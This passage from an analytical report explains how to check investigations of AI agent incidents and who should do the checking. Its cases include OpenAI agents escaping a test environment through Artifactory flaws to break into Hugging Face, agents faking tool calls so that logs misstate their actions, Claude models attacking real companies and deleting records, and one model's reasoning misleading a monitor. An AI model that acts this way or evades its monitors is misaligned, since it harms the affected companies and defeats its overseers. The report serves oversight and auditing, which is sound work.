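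Some findings would hold even if the sweeps made many errors. METR's figure of about 700 attackers comes from one of the sweeps, and if a quarter of those were mistakes, more than 500 agents would still have joined in. The finding that no agent tried to alert a human is more sensitive to error. A sweep with 80% recall would have a 20% chance of missing a single such case. If there were three cases, it would have a less than 1% chance of missing them all, assuming the misses were independent. The sweep is therefore decent evidence that agents did not do this often, but weak evidence that they never did it.

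GPT-5.6 Sol also traced the 100 messages. A missed match makes the dataset look less complete than it is, and a false match makes it look more complete. But each of the 93 successful traces points to one action in one transcript, so a person could check them all fairly quickly.

Anthropic had similar doubts about the AI graders that classified Claude's reasoning and answers. Its staff designed the graders and read the outputs they flagged, but could not verify everything. The company trusts comparisons between conditions more than individual percentages, because a grader that is too strict in one condition is usually too strict in the other. That argument fails if the condition affects the grader, for example if one set of transcripts contains more persuasive excuses.

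### Checking an AI reader

Using a model from another developer is the most direct protection against collusion, and it also reduces shared habits of interpretation. If a developer refuses to send its transcripts to a competitor, the reviewer can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the developer's own computers. A weaker model may miss more, so the reviewer should measure its recall as well. Models from different developers can also make the same mistake. Mythos 5's claims about a simulation misled an Anthropic monitor, and they might mislead another company's model too. Running the reading model both with and without the agent's reasoning would reveal some of these cases.

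Planted cases can measure how well the reader detects misconduct. Someone who did not write the reader's instructions adds misconduct, some obvious and some subtle, to copies of ordinary transcripts. If this includes faked tool calls, a few should involve a background process that the agent set up hours earlier, because METR thought its sweeps tended to miss these. The reviewer keeps a sealed list of the planted copies and removes them before counting real cases. A high score applies only to the kinds of misconduct that were planted, and a deceptive model that recognised the edited transcripts could report those and hide real misconduct.

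In blind double reading, two readers label the same transcripts without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles the disagreements. The readers can be people, or models from different developers. Their raw agreement can be misleading when most transcripts are harmless. Suppose each reader flags 10 transcripts out of 100, and they agree on 90 of the 100. This sounds good, but it means that only five transcripts are on both lists. Two readers who each flagged 10 at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

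kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value of 0.44 means the definition of misconduct probably needs work before anyone publishes a percentage.

Finally, people need to read samples that the AI did not choose. METR's researchers read some random passages, but their analysis agents selected most of the transcript text they read. A reviewer should draw one sample from the passages the model flagged, to measure precision, and another from those it did not flag, to look for misses. One person could read a hundred unflagged passages of 2,000 tokens each in about ten hours, which is enough to reveal a common failure but not a rare one. A person should also read the original passage and the surrounding text for any episode that a conclusion depends on. If there is no time for that, the report should label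 its account of the episode as an AI model's summary.

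## Checking the findings against evidence from outside the developer

Most readers of an incident report never see the developer's records, but they can still test some of the report's findings because an intrusion leaves traces on other people's computers. In the Hugging Face case, those people include the victim, the software company JFrog (which makes Artifactory), customers of the cloud company Modal, and a security firm that copied files the agents had left in public. Reviewers who have the developer's records also need this evidence, since one company's logs and transcripts can all be wrong in the same way.

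### From a report to a list of claims

The method has five steps:

1. Split the report into single claims. Each should have one subject, one action and, if possible, one time or number.
2. Note the evidence that the developer gives for each claim, which may be a log, a transcript, an interview, an inference or nothing.
3. Find a source that the developer does not control, and find out where that source got its information. A victim who learned a fact from the developer cannot confirm it.
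4. Write down what the source should contain if the claim is true, and only then look.
5. Record the claim as confirmed, contradicted or untested. If the source supports only half of it, split the claim again.

For example, OpenAI wrote that agents began exploiting a flaw in Artifactory on 8 July and reached the public internet that way. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, can confirm that the flaw existed. The evidence that agents exploited it is mostly in OpenAI's own logs. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents reached the bug tracker of the Chromium browser project at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, so the date could be checked against that site's logs, if its operator still has them.

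Comparing the developer's statements with each other takes little effort, so it should come first. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents also reached outside sites through Artifactory on 26 May, so 8 July is the start date only for the server that staff had rebuilt two days earlier. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model that did most of the attacking. According to the later technical report, staff found and shut down one more version from the same model family on 29 July. Both statements can be true if that version was a different model, but readers of the update would probably have assumed that the whole family was already shut down.

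Claims of the form "we found no evidence that" need different treatment because they report the result of a search. The reviewer has to ask what the staff searched and whether the event would have left a trace there. For example, OpenAI says it found no evidence that anyone ran the planted container image, and that it has no evidence connecting its agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May with the July attack.

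### How independent the outside sources are

The most detailed outside source is Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a timeline published on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face obtained logs from what it calls the launchpad, a Modal customer's machine that the agents used to run the attack. From these logs, it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

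The agents had full control of the launchpad, so they could have altered its logs. Hugging Face dealt with this by matching the actions to records from its own platform. Actions that involved only the launchpad or other companies' systems may be recorded only in the logs that the agents could have changed.

Hugging Face decoded most of the agents' encrypted commands with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. According to Channel 24's *Уперше в світі*, a Ukrainian news report, commercial models had refused to help because the logs contained attack code. Using GLM-5.2 also meant that Hugging Face's reading did not depend on any model that took part in the attack, whereas METR had to rely on an OpenAI model to read its evidence.

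However, the timeline is not fully independent, because OpenAI contributed to it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, is more independent because nobody there yet knew whose agents had attacked, and OpenAI first got in touch a day later, as a worried customer. But it was also less accurate. In Channel 24's summary of it, a malicious dataset had used two routes to run code on Hugging Face's machines. By 27 July, Hugging Face had established that one of them only returned the contents of files. A reviewer should keep both versions and mark which facts appeared before the developer was involved.

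The agents stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories, which provided another source of evidence. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a security firm reports that its monitoring found two of these repositories during the attack. The firm listed 544 files and retrieved 510. It used no data from OpenAI or Hugging Face and recorded the upload times on its own platform. Hugging Face also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where researchers with a subscription can still get them and repeat the analysis.

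The firm's files cover only eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours, and only the activity that passed through those two repositories. They are strong evidence for the events they record, but an event's absence from them is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

METR is outside OpenAI, but the evidence it reviewed came from inside the company. METR wrote its report without seeing OpenAI's, so it is the reader, not METR, who judges where the two reports agree or conflict.

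Combining these sources can be more informative than any one of them. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, a web page that replays the attack, shows activity spiking on the third day, 11 July. METR found that messages on the agents' board peaked on the same day. Hugging Face had no access to the board, and METR did not use Hugging Face's logs, so the agreement is good evidence of when the attack peaked. But even when a victim's logs show what an attacker did, they often don't show how many agents were involved. Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", while METR counted about 700. Much of the attack came through one launchpad, which probably made many agents look like a single attacker.

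### Eight claims in OpenAI's technical report

The table compares eight of OpenAI's claims with these sources and with *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a statement by JFrog, the software's maker. "Untested" means none of these sources contains a test by an outsider, though the claim may still be true.

| OpenAI's claim | Outside evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artifactory had unknown flaws that gave agents a way to the internet | JFrog confirmed the flaws and released a fix | Confirmed |
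| OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog on 6 July | JFrog wrote that OpenAI reported the flaws "immediately", without a date | Untested |
| Agents got into Hugging Face with malicious datasets, first to read files and later to run commands | Hugging Face described the same two techniques from its own logs | Confirmed |
| Within 13 hours of first running a command, agents had high-level access to several clusters | The files left in public show most of the steps, with times; Hugging Face described the same progression | Confirmed in outline |
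| Agents broke into a customer's container at Modal but did not compromise Modal's platform | Hugging Face recovered logs from the container; Modal stated that its platform was intact | Container confirmed; platform rests on Modal's word |
| Agents were trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions | METR found that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Contradicted in part |
| No tampering that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | METR found faked tool calls in about 7% of transcripts | Contradicted on one reading |
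| OpenAI's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach | None | Untested |

JFrog confirmed that the flaws existed, but not how the agents used them. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, pointed out that the release notes for the fixed version credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities. That total includes flaws that OpenAI's models found during the later review, so it is not the number used in the attack.

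Whether OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw "immediately", as JFrog says, depends on the date one counts from. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents used the flaw on 26 June, ten days before the company says it told JFrog. Staff recognised a security incident only on 5 July, so OpenAI may well have reported the flaw as soon as it understood the problem. JFrog added in August that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". If that event was the one on 5 July, the patches covered only the flaws known at the time, since agents got out again through a different one on 8 July. The dated first email to JFrog would show how soon OpenAI reported the flaw.

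The later reports suggest that OpenAI and Hugging Face were both right about the breach and had apparently described different steps of it. In July, OpenAI gave an example in which a model had used stolen credentials and unknown flaws to find a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that it was unclear how this fitted Hugging Face's account of a malicious dataset, which left the claim about the datasets in doubt. The later reports supplied the missing detail: agents found 14 users' credentials that allowed them to write to Hugging Face, and the next day one of them published the first malicious dataset there. A reviewer who finds a contradiction early should record its date and return to it, because later evidence may explain it.

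The two companies' timelines still differ on one point. The first action Hugging Face recorded was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and its replay places this in the third-party sandbox. According to OpenAI, agents shared instructions for breaking into that sandbox at 03:32 and first ran code there at 08:30. Hugging Face counts submissions to the application on that machine as well as commands, so its earliest entries may be attempts that came before the break-in. Comparing the two companies' entries for that morning would show whether this is right.

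The timing of the escalation has better support. OpenAI dates the first command on a Hugging Face worker machine to 16:07 on 11 July. The security firm's files start at 17:01 that day and end at 01:38 the next morning, about nine and a half hours after that command. They show agents taking full control of a host machine by three separate routes and exploiting an internal tool that manages access to clusters.

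The two companies' accounts of how much the agents took are harder to compare. OpenAI counted 41 Hugging Face worker machines on which agents had run code, while Hugging Face counted actions in its summary, so neither number can be used to check the other. Hugging Face wrote that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. OpenAI listed two private CyberGym files, of 16 and 731 megabytes, and rows from private datasets, including ten rows from a dataset for evaluating models. All of these could belong to the five datasets. To check, a reviewer would ask both companies for the dataset names and match them.

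News reports can leave out the uncertainty in a company's statements. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* stated more firmly than Hugging Face did that the five datasets held ExploitGym's solutions. The reviewer should always test the claim as the company originally worded it.

OpenAI's report quotes Modal's assurance that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way." Modal is the right company to ask, but it has an interest in reassuring its customers, and OpenAI did not describe the evidence behind the statement. Hugging Face said the same, but it had the container's logs, not Modal's, so its statement adds little. OpenAI's similar finding about Organization 1 is even harder for readers to check because they do not know which company to ask.

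#### Two claims that METR's findings call into question

OpenAI and Hugging Face both explained the attack as an attempt to get the test's solutions, although Hugging Face presented this as an inference. OpenAI kept this explanation in its report even though the report drew on METR's work, which pointed to the scorer instead.

The files left in public fit METR's explanation slightly better. Five of them came from an earlier agent's attempt at a security test and included the scorer's feedback, the agent's strategy notes and a transcript. An agent trying to fool the scorer would want to see how it had judged another attempt. One tool also searched a cluster for the names of the test and of the group that publishes its grading service. However, the agents also collected an inventory of the cloud account and looked through disk backups, and the security firm found nothing in the tools that would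 distinguish these agents from an attacker with much broader aims. Files can support an explanation of motive, but the agents' reasoning and tests on the model are better evidence.

Moving the solutions out of reach might prevent a repeat if the agents wanted the solutions, but it might not if they wanted to understand the scorer, because they could have attacked any system they thought might contain information about it.

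The dispute about tampering depends on what OpenAI meant by affecting the logs. If it meant that agents did not change the stored logs afterwards, the claim may be right. METR found no successful change but could not exclude one. If it meant that the logs show what the agents really ran, the claim is wrong, because METR found cases in which the logs did not. An agent that fakes a tool call can put a false entry in the log without changing the stored log later. The reviewer should therefore enter these as two separate claims in the table.

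#### Claims that only OpenAI has tested

OpenAI based its claim about monitoring on its own retrospective analysis, and METR's terms excluded safeguards. In a fair test, an outsider would receive a frozen copy of the monitor and a mix of transcripts from the attack and from ordinary runs. The outsider would count false alarms as well as detections, because staff soon ignore a monitor that goes off constantly. The mix should also include runs like the one in which Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

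OpenAI claims that the monitor would have paged its security team, not that the team would have stopped the run. Staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June, which gives some reason to doubt that an alert would have prevented the attack.

Two other claims may be correct, but outsiders also cannot test them without access to OpenAI's systems or models. OpenAI wrote that the incident did not affect its customers' data. It also reported that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and software from ChatGPT.

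### What CrowdStrike validated

OpenAI wrote that it engaged "external advisors, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings". In its account of the incident and the response, OpenAI does not identify any finding that CrowdStrike validated, the method it used or the evidence it examined. OpenAI also does not name the other advisers or report any disagreement. Its description of CrowdStrike's work appears to be the only public one.

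"Validate" could mean that CrowdStrike's examiners repeated the analysis from forensic images, or that they read a draft and found it reasonable. CrowdStrike may have done thorough work, but readers do not know which claims that work covered, so they cannot use it to change any result in the table from untested to confirmed.

CrowdStrike could fix this in a page or two. It could list the claims it tested, the records it used for each (with their hashes), what it did and what it found, along with any claims it was unable to test. It would not have to publish the records themselves.

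### Levels of assurance

Auditors also need to tell readers how much work supports a signed report. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards auditors use in many countries, therefore ties a report's wording to the kind of work done. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out specified steps and reports the results without drawing a conclusion. In an assurance engagement, the practitioner draws a conclusion with either limited or reasonable assurance. Reasonable assurance is the higher level, but it is not a guarantee.

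The last column applies each level to OpenAI's figure of 41 workers. The sentences are invented examples.

| Level | Work | Permitted form of words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | The steps agreed with the client, and no others | A factual result for each step | "We counted the separate workers in the log that OpenAI supplied and found 41." |
| Limited assurance | Enough questions, comparisons and tests to draw a meaningful but limited conclusion | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe..." | "...that the figure of 41 is materially wrong." |
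| Reasonable assurance | Enough testing to make the risk of missing a serious error acceptably low | "In our opinion, ... in all material respects" | "In our opinion, the figure of 41 is correct in all material respects." |

The first example would be true even if the log omitted half the workers, because the examiner counted only what the log contained. For limited assurance, the examiner would at least ask how staff had produced the log and compare it with other records. For reasonable assurance, the examiner would probably ask Hugging Face for its own list and investigate any differences.

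The level of assurance is separate from how much of the investigation report it covers. An examiner could give reasonable assurance on three minor claims and none on the rest. An honest assurance report therefore states the level for each claim, including those with none. It also discloses missing evidence. If the developer has wiped a machine that held important evidence, the examiner may have to qualify the conclusion or decline to give one, however careful the rest of the work was.

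Incident investigations do not fit this system perfectly. An auditor measures accounts against accounting rules, but no comparable rules define when a finding about an agent's motive is "correct in all material respects". Assurance is suitable for dates, counts and lists of affected systems, but not for explanations of why a model acted, which a reviewer should present as reasoned judgements with the evidence attached. For a first report after an incident, agreed-upon procedures are often the best choice, since they are quick and make it hard to claim more than the examiner found. The phrase "validated key findings" is not specific enough to place CrowdStrike's work at any of the three levels.

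### When a second look changes the account

In July, Anthropic gave a largely operational explanation, that Claude had mistaken its targets for simulations. Within six weeks, in September, Anthropic replaced it with an explanation based on two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

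Resampling and other experiments contributed to the change, but a much simpler test could have shown that part of the July explanation was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July explanation was applied to three incidents and did not fit this one. Checking it separately against the transcripts of each incident, which Anthropic already had, would have revealed the problem.

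The September version distinguishes between the models. Unlike Mythos 5, the internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, though it drew the wrong conclusion at first. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns where researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic was still reviewing itself with its own records. The new diagnosis is less flattering than the old one, so it is more believable than a revision that cleared the company would have been. But Anthropic has released only the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders cannot check its reading of the other incidents, and its assessment of the fourth incident was only preliminary. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5. The institute's records would be a good outside test of the diagnosis, but Anthropic left that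 incident for a later assessment.

METR's investigation is meant to provide the outside check on the four incidents, but METR does not appear to have published any findings yet. When it does, readers should look first at the claims that nobody else can test, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude never tried to conceal evidence.

In the Medicare case, the news outlet The Record used archived website code to question whether the agent's access was a hack at all. Web archives usually store the code that a site sends to visitors' browsers, not the code that runs on its server. Archived code can show that a function was open to anyone, which matters to whether the agent broke through a barrier, but it can't show what the agent did or which files it opened. Services Australia confirmed a vulnerability, but that doesn't settle whether the access was a hack either, because a function that is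 open to everyone can still be a security flaw. Checking the claim that the agent hacked the portal therefore means establishing separately what the agent sent, what the server was supposed to accept and what the agent had permission to do.

Transluce, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, found agent activity on US government sites. The strength of such a finding depends on the records that support it. A website's log shows that a request arrived, but the sender's address may belong to a cloud service with thousands of customers. To confirm who sent the request, a reviewer also needs a transcript showing a request for the same page at the same time.

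## Conflicts of interest and how to reduce them

Readers who cannot test a claim themselves have to rely on the analyst who did, so they need to know what that analyst stood to gain or lose. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that outside evaluators face possible conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess, and that they work without uniform rules. Some of these evaluators also investigate incidents, so their other dealings with developers are relevant to those investigations.

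A remedy for one kind of tie between analysts and developers may do nothing about another. For example, an analyst who takes no fee may still hope the developer will hire them.

### Fees and repeat business

An analyst who displeases a paying client risks losing all future work from that client, not just the fee for one report. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as the first outside evaluator to work inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now.

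Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude under a commercial partnership with Anthropic. If an assessment damaged Claude's reputation, Accenture could lose some of that business too, so it would have an incentive to be lenient even if a foundation paid for the evaluation. But Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, and the agreement lets it work for other developers, so it is under less pressure than a small security firm with one big client would be.

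The same questions apply to CrowdStrike, which validated findings for OpenAI while assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. A reader would want to know the fee for each task and whether OpenAI also buys CrowdStrike's security products.

### Dependence on future access

METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, but it cannot investigate a developer that refuses to give it access. METR wrote in a footnote to its Hugging Face report that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. It acknowledged that this dependence and its worry about discouraging future invitations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its claims and conclusions.

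This disclosure is unusually candid, but readers cannot tell which passages METR changed. A gentler tone would do little harm, but omitting an observation about OpenAI's conduct could do a lot. METR made the changes partly to make future investigations more likely, which is in the public interest, but a good motive can bias a report as much as a selfish one. METR could have listed each change it made for this reason and shown the list to a second reviewer.

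METR used roughly $400,000 in OpenAI credits to read the evidence. These credits were more like free use of a laboratory than income. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Such gifts are more like funding when they support work that METR would do anyway.

Evaluators that depend on developers for access sometimes still publish critical findings. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" in its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The finding was inconvenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. This shows that METR is willing to publish unwelcome conclusions, though it might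 write more bluntly if developers could not deny it access.

### Examining one's own work

Irregular built the tests that left Claude connected to the internet, then took part in Anthropic's first review of what went wrong. Even an honest firm may find it hard to recognise its own mistake, and it may also be liable for the damage.

Anthropic attributed the incident to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. That may be true, but it also suited both companies because it blamed neither. An independent reviewer would read the contract, the set-up instructions and the messages about internet access, then decide who misunderstood what. Irregular should supply those records and answer questions about them, but should not help decide the cause.

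Anthropic had the same conflict because its staff chose the contractor and ran the tests. Replacing Irregular with another firm would have removed Irregular's conflict but not Anthropic's.

### Jobs, shares and shared funders

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) collects several cases in which evaluators had personal ties to the companies they assessed. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. A third had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to the safety document for its model GPT-4o, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated that model.

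A former employee may feel loyal to the company or resent it, so it is hard to predict which way they might be biased. Someone who wants a job there has an obvious reason to please the company. A job offer may also include shares, which can be worth more than the salary if the company is about to go public.

Shareholdings can make an analyst too harsh as well as too lenient. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses models for OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor. Bak-Coleman noted that readers can't tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Readers should know when an analyst's investor could gain from bad news about a competitor, even if the investor has no control over the analyst.

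Funders can connect organisations that look separate. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) mapped the funding and staffing of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. It found that many of them had grown on donations from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and has given heavily to AI safety. By its account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, the head of Guidelight, one of the organisations it discusses, used to work for OpenAI and for a charity that funds such groups. A METR board member was also a founding adviser at Transluce.

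Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, but his map shows only that the ties exist, not that any of them changed a finding. The likely direction of any bias is also unclear, because a donor who fears an AI catastrophe may welcome alarming results while an investor prefers reassuring ones, and one person can be both. However, if two evaluators rely on funding from the same foundation, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

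### A field experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence that auditors' incentives change their findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the plant and the regulator.

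The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants could buy one for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300) and reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the others under the old one.

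| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in the first year, 35,000 to 52,500 in the second |
| Rechecks | Little oversight | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance | 29% | About 6% |

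Auditors under the new system knew that a recheck was possible but not when it would happen. Rechecks typically took place ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, which they measured by the gap between an auditor's readings and the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

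To compare the two systems, the researchers also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old one, without warning the auditors. The false readings at these plants tended to be just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. The share of false readings was 23 percentage points, or about 80%, lower under the new system.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants cut them most.

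The researchers introduced all the experiment's changes together, so they could not measure the effect of random assignment, central payment or rechecks alone. They did find non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped.

They also explained why each part depends on the others. Without rechecks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. Rechecks are a weak deterrent if auditors can still win clients by being lenient, and random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the work.

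Studies of financial ratings suggest a similar effect. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that companies paid seemed to have more business at stake. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, uses the 2008 financial crisis as a warning to AI policymakers. Banks paid agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant agency. Government certification of the agencies did not prevent this.

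### How far the Gujarat result applies to AI incidents

A developer that chooses its investigator, pays the bill and receives the report is in the same position as a plant under the old system. The incentive probably has some effect on AI investigations, but the 29% figure does not measure how often those investigations' findings are false. In Gujarat the market price was too low to cover honest work, and there is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic pay too little for it.

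The truth was also easier to measure in Gujarat, where an engineer could take another sample from a chimney and compare the numbers. Reviewers can recheck the counts and times in an incident report in the same way. They may even have the same records the analyst used, whereas a plant's emissions may change between visits. But no measurement settles whether an employee's decision was reasonable or how prominently a report should mention it, so an analyst who wants to please a developer can do so through emphasis and omission while keeping every number accurate.

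The accuracy payments also depended on each auditor visiting many plants. Serious AI incidents are rarer than plant audits and differ more from one another, so building a reliable score for an investigator would take years. Random assignment is also harder, because only a handful of organisations have investigated an AI agent's behaviour in depth, whereas the Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year.

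Finally, the plants had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. If nobody can act on the findings, better incentives for analysts may improve reports on AI incidents without changing what developers do.

### Eight remedies

If a third party, such as a regulator, an insurer or a professional body, appoints the analyst, the developer cannot choose a lenient one. Analysts also no longer need a reputation for leniency to get work. The main drawback is delay, which a list of approved teams on standby could reduce. The appointing body could pick at random from the teams with the right skills. However, the developer still controls the evidence, and the appointing body may have interests of its own.

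With pooled funding, no single company can stop paying an analyst who displeases it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Companies would have to agree on how to share the cost, and those with few incidents might resent paying for the others. An industry fund could also be too lenient about practices that all its members share, so people without ties to the companies should control the grants. Anthropic says it wants state or pooled funding in the long term.

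With a fixed fee, the payment does not depend on the conclusion, but a fee below the cost of the work rewards an analyst for skipping some of it. The right fee is also hard to set because nobody knows the size of an incident at the start. If a firm agrees to investigate for a fixed total that covers ten weeks, and in week eight it finds transcripts that would take another five weeks to read, it would have to pay for those weeks itself. A fixed daily rate solves this but rewards slow work, so extensions should require approval from whoever controls the funds.

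Banning analysts from doing other business with the developer addresses the Accenture problem. An analyst who sells nothing else to the developer has less to lose and is less likely to be judging its own earlier advice. But a ban would make many large security and consulting firms ineligible, because they sell to or work with most big technology companies. It also wouldn't cover business an analyst hopes to win later, unless the ban continued for some time after the report.

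Cooling-off periods limit investigators' employment ties to the developer. A rule might exclude anyone who worked for the developer in the previous two years and prohibit investigators from joining it for a year afterwards. The ban on joining may be hard to enforce in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, because state law voids most contracts that stop people from taking a job. A simpler rule would require investigators who begin talking to the developer about a job to report it at once and leave the investigation, though it would not cover informal hints about future work.

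Rotation limits how long an analyst can work with one client and is meant to keep the relationship from becoming too close. Before the experiment, Gujarat already barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, yet 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. Rotation does little if the next auditor also depends on the client's goodwill. It also adds work to AI investigations, because each new team has to learn how the developer's systems and records work.

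Rechecks make dishonesty risky for the analyst. Suppose that shading a report would bring an analyst a gain G, that the chance of a recheck is q, that a recheck detects the problem with probability d, and that the analyst would then lose L. Shading pays on average if:

G > q × d × L

If a dishonest report would win an analyst a $1 million contract, the chance of a recheck is 20%, and rechecks detect half of dishonest reports, the expected penalty is a tenth (0.2 × 0.5) of what the analyst would lose if caught. That loss must exceed $10 million to make dishonesty unprofitable, and few small firms have that much to lose. If every report is rechecked, the threshold falls to $2 million. Serious incidents are rare enough for a second team to recheck the most important claims in each one, although the developer must preserve the evidence and admit another group of outsiders.

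Publicly disclosing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy, but investigators and their families lose some privacy. It lets readers decide how much to trust a finding, though they seldom know how much to discount a report because of a tie. Disclosure also leaves the developer's power over the analyst unchanged. METR, for example, disclosed its concern about future cooperation and was still under the same pressure.

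None of these remedies prevents a developer from refusing to invite an analyst back. The developer could promise to give an analyst access for, say, two years, whatever the analyst finds. It would then have to publicly give a reason for ending that access early.

### The payment card industry's rules

The payment card industry has combined several of these remedies for more than a decade. When criminals steal card numbers from a shop or website, card companies such as Visa and Mastercard can require the business to hire a forensic firm that is qualified as a PCI Forensic Investigator. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the card companies founded, decides which firms qualify and publishes the list.

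The business chooses a firm from the list and pays it, but it can't choose one that has recently assessed its card security, because that firm might have to report its own mistakes. The investigator follows a standard report format and sends the findings to the business, its bank and the card companies. The Council can remove a firm from the list for poor work.

The most useful part of this system is that the card companies also read the investigator's report. The business would usually like to hear that the breach was small and that its security was adequate, but the card companies want the full list of stolen numbers because they have to deal with the fraud. An investigator who satisfies only the client risks a complaint from the card companies, which have the power to stop it from doing card investigations.

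The system still has conflicts of interest. The client chooses the firm, so firms compete for its business. The card companies also have an interest in the findings, because a finding that the client broke the security rules can help them make others pay for the losses, so an investigator can be independent of the client and still be under pressure from somebody else.

AI developers could adopt much of this without waiting for a law. Under similar rules, Irregular would have been a witness in Anthropic's review instead of a participant. CrowdStrike could have investigated for OpenAI only if it had not recently assessed OpenAI's defences, and it would have sent its findings to OpenAI and Hugging Face at the same time. AI has no equivalent of the card companies, which can insist on an investigation because businesses need to accept cards. Insurers or large customers might have similar leverage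 over a developer if they made such an investigation a condition of their contracts.

### The evaluators' letter and the AEF-1 standard

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Its signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and it explicitly covers the assessment of serious incidents. They set out five conditions:

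1. Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts. AI companies do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Companies use several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board, and the company can redact only for limited reasons and within a time limit.
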